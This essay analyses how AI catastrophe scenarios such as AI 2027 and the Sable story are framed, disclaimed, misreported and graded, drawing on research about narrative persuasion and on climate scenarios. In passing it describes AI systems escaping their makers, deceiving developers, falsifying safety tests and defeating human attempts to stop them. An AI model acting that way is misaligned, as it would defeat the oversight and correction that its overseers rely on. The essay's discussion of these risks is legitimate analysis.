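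People who don't reach the foreword may miss the qualifications. The AI Futures Project's *Our first project*, the blog post that launched the scenario, calls it a "comprehensive and detailed scenario forecast". According to the post, the scenario projects the complete automation of coding in early 2027 and an intelligence explosion later that year. The post mentions the two endings but not that the story is one of many. Search engines and link previews can display the description built into the scenario's web page, "A research-backed AI scenario forecast."

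On 22 November 2025, nearly eight months after publication, the team added a note to the foreword "to prevent misunderstandings". They wrote that they didn't know exactly when artificial general intelligence would arrive, that 2027 was their modal (most likely) year when they published, and that their medians were "somewhat longer". The words "somewhat longer" link to a page about right-skewed histograms, which have a long tail on the right.

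The note should stop careful readers from treating 2027 as a deadline. But the most likely year could have a 15% or a 40% chance, and the note doesn't give the figure, though it links to the team's latest forecasts. It also covers only the date, so readers still don't know how likely the authors think it is that an AI system would deceive its makers, or that a committee would let it continue.

### An uncertain path to a certain outcome

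Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares frame their story differently in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The introduction distinguishes easy calls about the future from hard ones. For example, it is easy to predict that a beginner will lose to a top chess program, but very hard to predict the moves. The middle part, titled "One Extinction Scenario", tells how an AI system called Sable escapes from its makers and eventually kills everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares consider human extinction an easy call, even though they think the route Sable takes is hard to predict.

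This framing makes the claim much clearer than "one of many possible futures" does, because critics can see that calling one of Sable's schemes far-fetched doesn't answer the claim. But the story can't support it much either, so readers have to judge the claim by the rest of the book.

The claim is also conditional, as the title shows. A reader who fully accepts it should still think this kind of extinction is no more likely than someone building superintelligence.

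Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the foundation Open Philanthropy, calls the stories in his 2023 essay *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe* stylised. He offers them as a way to picture what could happen and leaves most of the argument to his other essays. In the stories, the world does little to prepare for the dangers of AI.

That last assumption matters if readers want to use the story to estimate a probability. Suppose a catastrophe is 40% likely if the world doesn't prepare, and there is a 50% chance that it won't. Unprepared futures then contribute 20 percentage points to the total risk. A reader who remembers the 40% but forgets that it assumes no preparation will overestimate that contribution by a factor of two.

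### Warnings about errors in stories

A disclaimer is useful only if it changes what readers take from the story. The closest experiments tested whether people pick up false facts from fiction after a warning. In *Learning errors from fiction*, Marsh and Fazio (2006) had students read stories containing factual errors and later measured how much the students relied on those errors.

In the first of their three experiments, warning students that fiction may contain errors did not reduce their reliance on the stories. In the second, everyone received a warning, and some students read versions written for 11- and 12-year-olds, which should have left them more attention for spotting mistakes but did not reduce their reliance either. In the third, students pressed a key whenever they noticed an error, and relied on the errors less, but still relied on some. Dreyer (2013), summarising the work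 for a research bulletin on fiction, adds that students repeated about 5% of the errors they had noticed while reading.

Marsh and Fazio conclude that readers can check a story as they go but only do so if something keeps reminding them. A single sentence in a foreword is the kind of warning that failed. But Eslick, Fazio and Marsh (2011) found in *Ironic effects of drawing attention to story errors* that pointing readers towards a story's errors could have the opposite of the intended effect.

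The wording of a warning seems to matter too. *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation*, a 2010 study of why people keep relying on retracted information, compared a general reminder that reports aren't always properly checked with a detailed explanation of how retracted information still affects people. The detailed warning worked better, but it did not remove the effect.

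All this concerns false statements. A detail in an AI scenario is usually an uncertain claim about the future, so readers can't check it by remembering the right answer. It is therefore probably harder to resist than an error about a familiar fact.

### Labelling a story as fact or fiction

Green and Brock (2000), in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, tested the effect of labelling a story as fact or fiction. In their first three experiments, a total of 440 students read "Murder at the Mall", a true account of a psychiatric patient stabbing a little girl to death in a shopping centre. Some copies carried a bold notice that the events had happened recently and been reported in an Ohio newspaper. Others said that it was a short story from a fiction magazine and that any resemblance to real people was a coincidence. In the third experiment, some students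 read that it was a doctor's dream.

The students then answered questions such as how often stabbings happen and whether psychiatric patients should be allowed out unsupervised. Their average answers did not differ significantly by label in any of the three experiments.

One possible reason is that about a third of the students could not correctly say afterwards whether they had read a true story, even when the notice was at the top of every page. Among those who did remember, there were a few inconsistent differences. In the first experiment, readers of the "fiction" thought violence more common, while in the second, readers of the "true" story moved further towards its message on two other subjects.

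Green and Brock therefore made the label harder to miss in a fourth experiment, which used a different story. In it, a boy and his dog are stranded on the ice without food, and neither harms the other. Before reading, students had to mark whether the story was fact or fiction, and the researchers then gave them the correct answer. This time 154 of the 165 readers remembered the label, but it still had no detectable effect. On a seven-point scale of agreement with the story's message about loyalty and friendship, readers averaged 4.75, compared with 4.50 for people who had not read the story.

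How absorbed people were in the story mattered more. The researchers asked some students to look for words that a ten-year-old might not understand. Those students were less absorbed, and their agreement averaged 4.65, compared with 4.86 for students who read normally. In the second experiment, students also circled passages that rang false. The more absorbed half circled about 4 passages on average, and the less absorbed half between 10 and 11. Absorption may make people less critical, or noticing such passages may make it harder to become absorbed.

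Ignoring the label can be reasonable. A fable about a dog can make a good point about loyalty whether or not the dog existed. The label should matter more for a belief about how often people get stabbed, because only a real murder is evidence of that. Still, one murder is weak evidence about a whole country, so even perfectly rational readers might have given the same answers under either label.

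In *Fact Versus Fiction Labeling*, Chung, Garst and colleagues (2006) found the same result with a speech instead of a story. In two experiments with 392 students, some believed that the speech came from a real event and others that it came from a drama. The label didn't change how persuasive the speech was overall, but students seemed to examine it more critically when they thought it was real. If that also holds for scenarios, a writer who calls an AI story fiction to make readers more careful with its claims may make them less careful.

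None of these experiments tested a statement such as "this is one of many possible futures". Such a statement gives readers a rough idea of how probable a story is, whereas the label "fiction" describes its origin. The results do suggest that it is worth checking whether readers remember a disclaimer before assuming it has worked, and that a disclaimer may fail even when readers remember it.

### Does a story persuade more as the label fades?

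A label might work at first and then become less effective. Psychologists use the term "sleeper effect" for a message becoming more persuasive over time. One explanation is that people remember the message but forget why they discounted it. A reader might dismiss an account of an AI takeover as only a story, and a month later remember the takeover but not why they dismissed it.

In *Persuasive Effects of Fictional Narratives Increase Over Time*, Appel and Richter (2007) looked for this in 81 people in Cologne. Of these, 58 read a 19-page story about a kidnapping, and the other 23 read an unrelated story. The characters in the kidnapping story make claims about the world. Half of the claims are true and half are false, such as the claim that exercise weakens the heart and lungs. Half the participants rated the claims on a nine-point scale immediately, and the other half did so about two weeks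 later.

| | Rated immediately | Rated two weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in belief after reading a false claim | −0.34 | −0.61 |
| Shift in belief after reading a true claim | 0.00 | 0.15 |

The figures compare readers of the kidnapping story with readers of the other story. A negative figure means readers moved away from the truth. False claims misled both groups, and seem to have misled people more after two weeks.

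The evidence for that growth is weaker than the title suggests. The two averages for false claims each have a standard error, a measure of chance variation, of 0.13. The gap between them is 0.27, about one and a half times its own standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. The test that reached significance also included the rise for true claims. Appel and Richter compared different people at the two times, and they did not test whether anyone had forgotten that the story was fiction. They suggest reminding some readers of the source before they answer, which should prevent the growth if forgetting causes it.

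Larger reviews have not found that the effects of stories generally grow over time. *The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment* (Rahmani, Montano and colleagues, 2025) combined 77 experiments on radio, television and film. Compared with no message or an unrelated one, stories shifted people by 0.27 standard deviations immediately afterwards and by 0.20 after more than a day. Those averages come from partly different studies, and the difference between them is not statistically significant. But the effect shrank in almost all the studies that measured the same story at both times.

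Oschatz and Marker (2020), in *Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research*, examined whether stories remain more persuasive than other kinds of message over time. In 14 studies, the advantage of stories was 0.14 standard deviations at first and 0.16 when measured again up to six months later, which is no reliable change. Oschatz and Marker found no clear advantage for beliefs at either time.

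These reviews are evidence against a general sleeper effect, but most of the studies were about health or prejudice, and few tested false claims in a story that readers would want to discount. Appel and Richter's result could still hold for such claims. It is safer for a writer on AI to assume that a story's influence fades slowly, and that readers may forget the disclaimer before they forget the plot.

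### Can a disclaimer protect the writer from being wrong?

These results give some support to the objection that disclaimers let writers claim foresight if events resemble their story and say it was only one possible future if they don't. A vivid story can change readers' beliefs however it is labeled.

The foreword to *AI 2027* describes an earlier scenario that Kokotajlo wrote in August 2021. The authors say that it got many things wrong but was surprisingly successful overall. They name four successes, including export controls on AI chips and training runs costing $100 million, but none of the mistakes. Predicting those things more than a year before ChatGPT was impressive, but readers can't judge the record without knowing how many predictions he made and how confident he was in each. The foreword does link to a fuller evaluation.

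The authors reply that the objection applies less to them because their predictions are concrete. They write that "sticking our necks out" and encouraging others to publish their disagreements make it possible to see years later who was right. This is a good defence of giving dates, because within months readers will be able to check whether AI has completely automated coding by early 2027, whereas they could never check a warning that AI may soon transform software.

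A date without a probability still lets the authors excuse a wrong forecast, though. If the automation is late, they can truthfully say that the date was only their best guess. They would have to admit a bad miss if they had given a 90% chance of automation by then, but would have little to explain if they had given 30%.

Even a stated probability is hard to check against a single event, so the writer has to give probabilities for several. Suppose she gives each of ten claims a 70% chance of coming true by a given date, and only three do. If her probabilities were right and the claims were independent, three or fewer would come true about 1% of the time. But the claims in a scenario usually depend on one another, since slow progress in AI would delay all of them, so the result would be weaker evidence that her probabilities were wrong.

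Readers most want to know how likely the exact story is and how likely it is that everyone dies, but nobody can usefully check either probability. The exact story will almost certainly not happen, whether its author gave it 1% or 0.001%, and if everyone dies, nobody will be left to compare forecasts. Writers can only be held accountable for intermediate claims, such as that an AI system will have falsified safety tests by a certain year. So the objection is right about vague disclaimers, but it is also a reason to give probabilities for a story's intermediate claims.

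### Rewriting a vague disclaimer

Here is an invented disclaimer for the electricity grid story, of a common kind:

> This story describes one of many possible futures. Its details are uncertain, but we hope it starts a conversation about the risks of AI.

Nobody could disagree with it, and it gives readers nothing to work with. A better version would state the chance of the exact story, the chance of the outcome, and which details the argument needs. The figures here are invented too:

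> We think there is about an 8% chance that events will follow this story in every detail. We put the chance that people permanently lose control of an AI system they depend on by 2050, in this way or any other, at 25%. Every route we have found needs four things to happen: people give an AI system work they can't easily take back, the system has a goal its makers did not intend, nobody discovers and corrects this in time, and people try to stop the system and fail. The argument does not depend on the year 2031, the electricity grid, a board afraid of its rival, or copies in foreign data centres, which we chose to make the story easier to follow.

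This helps a critic see which estimate her objection affects. If she thinks no government would let an AI system run the grid, she disagrees with the 8% but not necessarily with the 25%. If she thinks testing would reveal the unintended goal, she disagrees with the 25% and can calculate how much her objection lowers it. Four steps with a 71% chance each, given the earlier ones, multiply to about 25%. If she lowers the third to 30% and keeps the others, the total falls to about 11%.

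The writer should also say what would change her mind. She might add that a reliable test for unintended goals would lower her estimate from 25% to 5%. Readers would then have something to watch for long before 2050, and they could object if such a test appeared and she didn't lower her estimate.

Where she puts all this may matter as much as the wording. Marsh and Fazio's students needed reminders while they were reading, so she could repeat the relevant figure beside each scene. In *AI 2027*, for example, a note next to the passage on the AI systems' goals could have given Lifland's rough estimate of 10% or 20%. She could also borrow from Green and Brock's fourth experiment and ask readers on the website, before the story begins, whether the 8% refers to the exact story or to the outcome. Most readers in that experiment remembered the label after answering a similar question. To test whether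 this would also change what people believe about AI, a researcher could randomly give readers the old disclaimer, the new one or none, and ask them for both probabilities straight afterwards and again a few weeks later.

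## Whether readers take scenarios as illustrations or as predictions

In early January 2026, several news outlets reported that the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, had pushed back its forecast of the end of humanity. The project had just released a new forecasting model, with later dates than those in the story. It found the coverage so misleading that it published a correction the same month. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists substantial errors by the Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post, the Daily Mirror and the business magazine Inc. The journalists had treated the story as a forecast, as its authors had invited them to do, but they misreported the forecast.

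### How a change of mind became a seven-year delay

The team made three complaints:

- The Guardian, Inc and the Daily Mirror implied that the authors had been confident AI would reach some milestone in 2027.
- All of the outlets except Inc compared the authors' old modal (most likely) date with new dates of a different kind, such as medians.
- The same four newspapers presented dates from the project's website as Kokotajlo's view, although the site had calculated them from Lifland's assumptions.

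The worst mistake was in Inc's *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026), which, according to a blog's copy, said Kokotajlo had predicted that the world would end in April 2027. In *AI 2027*, almost everyone dies in only one of the two endings, and that happens in 2030.

The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'* was more careful, telling readers that 2027 was the authors' most likely year and that extinction was one possible outcome. It also quoted Kokotajlo saying that the team's forecasts were already later than 2027 when the scenario came out. But it compared 2027 with the new model's dates, the 2030s for automated coding and 2034 for superintelligence, and called the difference a delay of about three years. Superintelligence arrives in late 2027 in the story, so by the newspaper's figures its date had slipped by more than six years. The Irish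 technology site TechCentral.ie also gave 2034 as the new date. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) introduced Kokotajlo as a "Leading AI Doomsayer".

Comparing a mode with a median can create a false impression of delay. The invented forecast in the first section had a most likely year of 2028 and a median of 2030. A reporter who noted the first figure one year and the second the next would announce a two-year delay, even though the forecaster had not changed her mind.

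Kokotajlo really had changed his mind, but the size of the change depends on which figures one compares.

| Comparison | At publication | January 2026 | Apparent delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's most likely year for artificial general intelligence | 2027 | About 2028 or 2029 | 1–2 years |
| His median for the same milestone | 2028 | December 2030 | About 2.5 years |
| His old most likely year and his new median | 2027 | December 2030 | About 3.5 years |
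| The story's date for superintelligence and the website's date | Late 2027 | 2034 | More than 6 years |

Only the first two rows compare equivalent figures. Even the larger of those two changes is small compared with the earlier changes in Kokotajlo's median, which moved from about 2070 in 2018 to 2027 by the end of 2022.

The website's date came from a single run of the model with every assumption set to its median value, so that date was not a median either. Suppose a milestone needs two breakthroughs, and each has a 50% chance of happening by 2030. A run with both at their medians gives 2030. But if the two are independent, there is only a 25% chance that both will have happened by then, so the median date for the milestone is later.

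### The authors' share of the blame

The team conceded that the comparison was tricky because it had not reported its old medians or its new most likely year very prominently. The old median was public, though, in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. There, Scott Alexander asked whether the team really thought things would move so fast and answered "Sort of no". He explained that Kokotajlo's median had slipped to 2028 and that other members, himself included, had later ones. He suggested thinking of the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning one faster than about 80% of the futures the team could imagine.

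That gives a very different impression from the foreword, where the authors call the story their best guess. Both descriptions can be true, but a reporter who read only the scenario's website would have seen only one.

Lifland told AXRP that more people focused on the date than the team had expected, partly because of the title. He thought this was partly good, because many readers correctly concluded that artificial general intelligence could arrive soon. But others fixated on exactly 2027, or were annoyed to find that 2027 wasn't the authors' median forecast.

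He also recalled that journalists had credited Kokotajlo with Lifland's numbers even though a note beside the graphs identified them as Lifland's. Green and Brock's readers had similarly overlooked bold notices. The team changed the website to open with Kokotajlo's assumptions, so that visitors who ignored the note would still credit him with his own forecast. Similarly, if most people will remember only one date from a scenario, it may be better to put the median in the title than to use another date and explain why in a foreword.

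### Grading the story against events

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, compared the first part of the story with what had happened. They turned each numerical prediction into a pace, where 100% means that reality kept up with the story and 50% means that it moved half as fast. Overall, they estimated a pace of about 65%. These are three of the predictions:

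| Prediction | In the story | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software problems, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading AI company's annualised revenue at the end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading AI company reaches a value of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

They judged most of the other predictions to be on pace. In the story, AI agents were ordering food and filling in spreadsheets by mid-2025 but struggling to attract users, which is roughly what happened. Programmers in the story also gave AI agents instructions through workplace chat programs, which turned out to be less common than predicted.

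The overall figure depends on how the results are averaged. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged over categories of prediction, which gave between 58% and 66%. Averaging over individual predictions gave 75%, but they considered that a worse measure. Even a single prediction could have two grades. The length of the coding tasks that AI can complete was growing at 104% of the pace in one central projection from the team's April 2025 model, but at 66% of the pace in the team's original published graph, which contained an error.

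More data later raised the estimate. A July 2026 note put the pace at about 75%, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put it at 70–90% in August.

Grading a scenario surely invites readers to treat it as a forecast, and the authors readily treated theirs as one. They wrote that they had put a lot of effort into making concrete, falsifiable predictions and were now gaining an additional way to forecast AI progress. The story covers the 32 months from its publication in April 2025 to the arrival of superintelligence in December 2027. At 65% of that pace, superintelligence would arrive after 49 months, in May 2029, and at 75% it would arrive after 43 months, in November 2028. The authors then allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, which moved the 65% result to mid-2030.

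In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) cited the 65% grade as one reason for moving the team's forecasts earlier. The team had written the story to show what its forecasts might look like in practice, and a year later used the story as evidence for new forecasts.

Measuring pace works reasonably well for quantities that grow steadily, such as revenue, but it assumes that reality is following the same path as the story, only faster or slower. It doesn't work for single events, such as China stealing an AI system or a committee voting. A reader could still apply the calculation to the extinction in mid-2030 and conclude that it will now happen in early 2033, although the grades contain no evidence about whether it will happen at all.

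A pace also doesn't show whether the authors were overconfident. The researchers who ran the forecasting tournament could measure overconfidence because every forecaster gave probabilities. *AI 2027* gave only one figure for the SWE-bench score, so readers can see that it was about 10 points too high, but they can't tell whether the result would have surprised the authors.

Scenarios are still worth grading, and the authors did publish the results when progress was behind the story's schedule. It would help to report the pace of the trends separately from which of the story's events have happened, have failed to happen, or are not yet due.

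### Back to 2027

The team moved its forecasts earlier again during 2026. The next table gives two authors' median forecasts for the arrival of an automated coder, an AI system so good that a leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for programming.

| Month of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
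| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

Even a careful listener to the August episode of AXRP could end up with old numbers, because Lifland recorded the interview before the April revision and gave his January figures.

The medians also don't show how uncertain the authors were. In August, Lifland gave a 10% chance that the automated coder would arrive by June 2027 and a 10% chance that it would arrive after October 2070. A two-year shift in the median of such a wide forecast is an ordinary revision, but a headline that gives only the median makes the earlier forecast look like a failure.

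Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) revised their forecasts again on 10 November 2026, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. The independent evaluator METR had newly estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because AI was helping with the research. Lifland and colleagues calculated that this AI-driven acceleration had come five months earlier than in *AI 2027*. Their own model had given it less than a 4% chance, even with Kokotajlo's assumptions. They all now thought that an AI system able to replace a company's entire human research staff would probably arrive in 2027. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

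The full title of the post continues "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". The words "After All" suggest that the team had predicted 2027, wavered, and then turned out to be right. In January the team had objected when newspapers implied that it had been confident of 2027. The new title is more defensible than those articles, because by November the team thought an AI researcher of this kind was likely to arrive in 2027. But the title will make it harder to persuade anyone that the team originally meant 2027 only as the most likely year.

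The title also omits the forecast's condition that nobody deliberately slows AI development by a substantial amount. The authors call such a slowdown "incredibly urgent", so the outcome in the title becomes less likely as the post persuades more people. Suppose there is a 70% chance of such an AI researcher in 2027 if nobody slows down, and a 30% chance of a slowdown long enough to rule it out. The overall chance is then 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%.

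Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, condensed the forecast further. He first gives the 35–65% range correctly, but then writes, "In short, they predict superintelligence in 2027." The team uses "superintelligence" for a later milestone than AI that matches the top experts. Tadepalli's main objection depends on distinguishing these milestones. He argues that METR's report is evidence about how soon AI will automate AI research, but not about how soon it will then surpass experts in every other field, which may require data that is slow to collect. A reader who remembers only "2027" can't tell which step he disputes.

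Dates can also make people seem to disagree more than they do. In the introduction to *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate between Kokotajlo and the AI researcher Ege Erdil, Patel (2026) writes that Kokotajlo "of course, expects superintelligence next year", while Erdil's median for full automation is 2040, which makes them sound 13 years apart. But Patel also asked both men how likely an intelligence explosion was to produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil said around 20% and Kokotajlo more than 50%, and both agreed that this was not a huge difference.

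### A worst case called "business as usual"

*AI 2027* tells mainly one story, so readers had only one date to focus on. Climate scientists also had trouble with readers focusing on a single scenario, even though it was part of a set.

For much of the 2010s, climate modellers worked with four pathways for greenhouse gases up to 2100. The highest was RCP8.5, named after the extra 8.5 watts per square metre of heating it would cause by then. It described a world with a large population, slow technological progress, heavy use of coal and no climate policy. Its developers placed it near the top of the range of futures without climate policy, and the four pathways came with no probabilities. Yet many researchers and journalists called RCP8.5 "business as usual", as if it were what would happen unless governments acted.

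In a 2020 commentary in Nature, *Emissions – the 'business as usual' story is misleading*, Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters asked their colleagues to stop presenting RCP8.5, a worst-case emissions scenario, as the likely outcome. They pointed out that RCP8.5 would require about five times as much coal use by the end of the century. They thought existing policies were leading to about 3°C of warming, compared with nearly 5°C under RCP8.5. They also worried that people who mistook the worst case for the likely one might conclude that it was too late to act.

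Christopher Schwalm, Spencer Glendon and Philip Duffy defended the pathway later that year in *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions*. They found that total carbon dioxide emissions since 2005 had been within 1% of RCP8.5, and argued that the pathway was also the best match up to mid-century under current and stated policies. Hausfather and Peters replied that the match depended on land-use emissions, and that fossil fuel emissions were falling below the pathway.

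This defence of RCP8.5 has the same weakness as a grade for *AI 2027*. A pathway can match emissions closely for 15 years and still be a poor guide to 2100, because most of the coal it requires would be burned later. A better defence is that RCP8.5 can be worth studying even if it is unlikely. An engineer designing a sea wall, for example, has good reason to study a future with a 5% chance of happening, as long as she knows the probability is that low.

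*The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7*, a 2025 draft by Detlef van Vuuren and colleagues, describes the newest set of scenarios for climate models. Its top scenario has lower emissions than the previous one. They consider the previous level implausible now because renewable energy has become cheaper, governments have adopted climate policies, and emissions have recently grown more slowly. They gave the scenarios plain names such as "High", "Medium" and "Very Low", and a journalist would find it harder to mistake "High" for "business as usual".

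Readers who took RCP8.5, a high-emissions climate scenario, for a forecast will see its replacement as an admission of error. But the scenario became implausible partly because people acted on warnings about climate change, and a warning that people act on later looks the same as a wrong forecast.

### Forecast, warning, advice or entertainment

Readers can take a catastrophe story as a forecast, a warning, policy advice or entertainment, and people have taken *AI 2027* in all four ways. Inc took it as a forecast. Sergey thought most people would take its two endings as advice. The Independent quotes Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, who valued it as a warning. He disagrees with the dates but thinks the project starts important discussions about reducing the risks. The newspaper also reports that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus compared it to a Netflix thriller and called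 its narrative "pure science fiction mumbo jumbo". Marcus meant this as criticism, but some people may have read it because it resembles a thriller.

The probability a writer should give depends on whether readers take a scenario as an illustration or as a prediction. For example, a writer might think an AI catastrophe is 40% likely if governments do nothing and 10% likely if they sign a safety agreement, and that there is a 50% chance they will sign.

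| Reading | What the reader thinks the writer means | The figure she needs |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | This is what will probably happen | 25%, the overall chance |
| Warning | This could happen if nobody acts | 40%, the chance without an agreement |
| Policy advice | Governments should sign | 30 percentage points, the reduction in risk |
| Entertainment | This makes a good story | None |

If the writer publishes only the 25%, a reader looking for a warning will underestimate the danger of doing nothing, and if she publishes only the 40%, a reader looking for a forecast will think the catastrophe more likely than she does. The 30-point difference is most useful to an official deciding whether to sign. According to Axios, Vice President JD Vance was an early reader of *AI 2027*, and an official in his position would learn little about what to do from either the 25% or the 40%.

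Writers seldom give more than one of these numbers. Kokotajlo gives humanity roughly a 25–30% chance of reaching the future he hopes for, in which countries agree to limit AI development and can check that the others comply, according to Rodriguez's summary of a podcast interview with him. This overall forecast doesn't show how much an agreement would reduce the danger, because it also depends on how likely he thinks an agreement is.

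If governments sign the agreement and a decade passes without a catastrophe, someone who read the story as a forecast will think it was wrong, while someone who read it as a warning may give it some of the credit. A writer could use the second reading to excuse any failed prediction, so she has to say beforehand which action she thinks would prevent the catastrophe. If she names the agreement, and governments never sign it but the catastrophe still doesn't happen, her 40% estimate looks less plausible and she can't claim that her warning prevented it.

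News reports can label a scenario differently from its authors. Axios called *AI 2040: Plan A* a "New warning" in its headline and a proposal in its report, and referred to both it and *AI 2027* as essays. The authors call *AI 2040: Plan A* a recommendation and *AI 2027* a "scenario forecast". A reader who first hears about the group through such a report could reasonably think that both are forecasts, or that both are advice.

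### What experiments have asked readers

No published trial seems to have varied how many AI catastrophe stories people read and then asked them what they thought the writers were claiming. The most similar experiments measured whether readers found a text convincing, or whether it made a danger feel closer.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with a background in machine learning, most of them academic researchers. Each person read one of four texts, chosen at random:

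- an excerpt in which Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, summarises the fear that AI could pursue the wrong goals
- a well-known warning by Bill Joy that is mainly about other technologies
- part of *Situational Awareness* by Leopold Aschenbrenner, which Field chose as a vivid scenario set in the near future
- a Wired news story about AI that mentioned neither artificial general intelligence nor human extinction.

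Participants rated their agreement with nine statements before and after reading, such as that AI researchers "should be concerned about catastrophic risks". Concern rose slightly, but the change was too small to be clear evidence of an effect. Field found no significant differences between the texts, including between the vivid scenario and the ordinary news story.

The experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 per text. Answers typically varied by about 1.2 points on the five-point scale, so the averages for two texts would have had to differ by about 0.7 points to be statistically significant. Comparing each person's answers before and after reading makes smaller changes detectable. But many of these experts already had firm views, so members of the public might react more strongly.

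Field also asked whether people found the arguments and evidence in the text they read "plausible and convincing". Russell's excerpt was rated highest. But someone can find a story plausible as one possible future without finding it convincing as a forecast, and a single rating doesn't separate the two. The written comments suggest that people were judging different things. One person criticised the storytelling as "the usual dramatic narrativization of events", while another criticised the forecasting, saying the writer had naively extended a trend from a graph.

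Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The As-If Machine*, tested stories that people wrote about themselves with an AI program. The program used participants' descriptions of their circumstances to begin a story in which something had gone wrong in their lives. Participants then continued the story for six or seven minutes while the program suggested words. In the first experiment, with 1,007 people, the problem was a 14-month wait to see a medical specialist after cuts to research funding. In the second, with 894 people, it was a cyberattack on satellites. Other participants either read an expert-written story on the same subject or used the program to write about something unrelated.

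Writing a personal story made the issue feel closer than reading the expert's story did, by 0.36 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.38 in the second. It increased support for protecting satellites by 0.54 standard deviations, but support for science funding by only 0.16. Effects tended to be larger among people who knew little about the subject. If people respond the same way to stories about AI catastrophes, a vivid story may influence the public more than it influenced Field's experts.

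When participants in the first experiment were asked what had worked, the 14-month wait was their second most common answer, and it was also their second most common complaint. One participant objected that such a wait "across all places seemed unrealistic". The program had described one appointment in one person's imagined life, but the participant took it as a claim about waiting times everywhere. A reader who rejects *AI 2027* because no company will be as far ahead as OpenBrain may also be treating an example as a general claim.

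Implausibility was the most common complaint in the satellite experiment, accounting for 29 of the 78 substantive criticisms from a group of 298 people who had used the program to write about an attack. One of them called the story "a bit too doomsday to be believable". These complaints were more common than in the science funding experiment, yet the satellite stories changed opinions far more. Disbelief among some participants evidently did not prevent a large average effect, although Ashkinaze and colleagues did not report whether the people who complained had changed their own minds.

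About 17% of the criticisms in the satellite experiment were that the story described disruption to one person's life without explaining how an attack had caused it or how better security could prevent it. Ashkinaze and colleagues asked whether an attack felt concrete and relevant, but not how likely people thought it was. A reader could finish the story convinced that her bank card, phone and journey to work depend on satellites, support more spending to protect them, and still think an attack improbable. She would have taken the story as a warning, but her answers could have matched those of someone who took it as a forecast.
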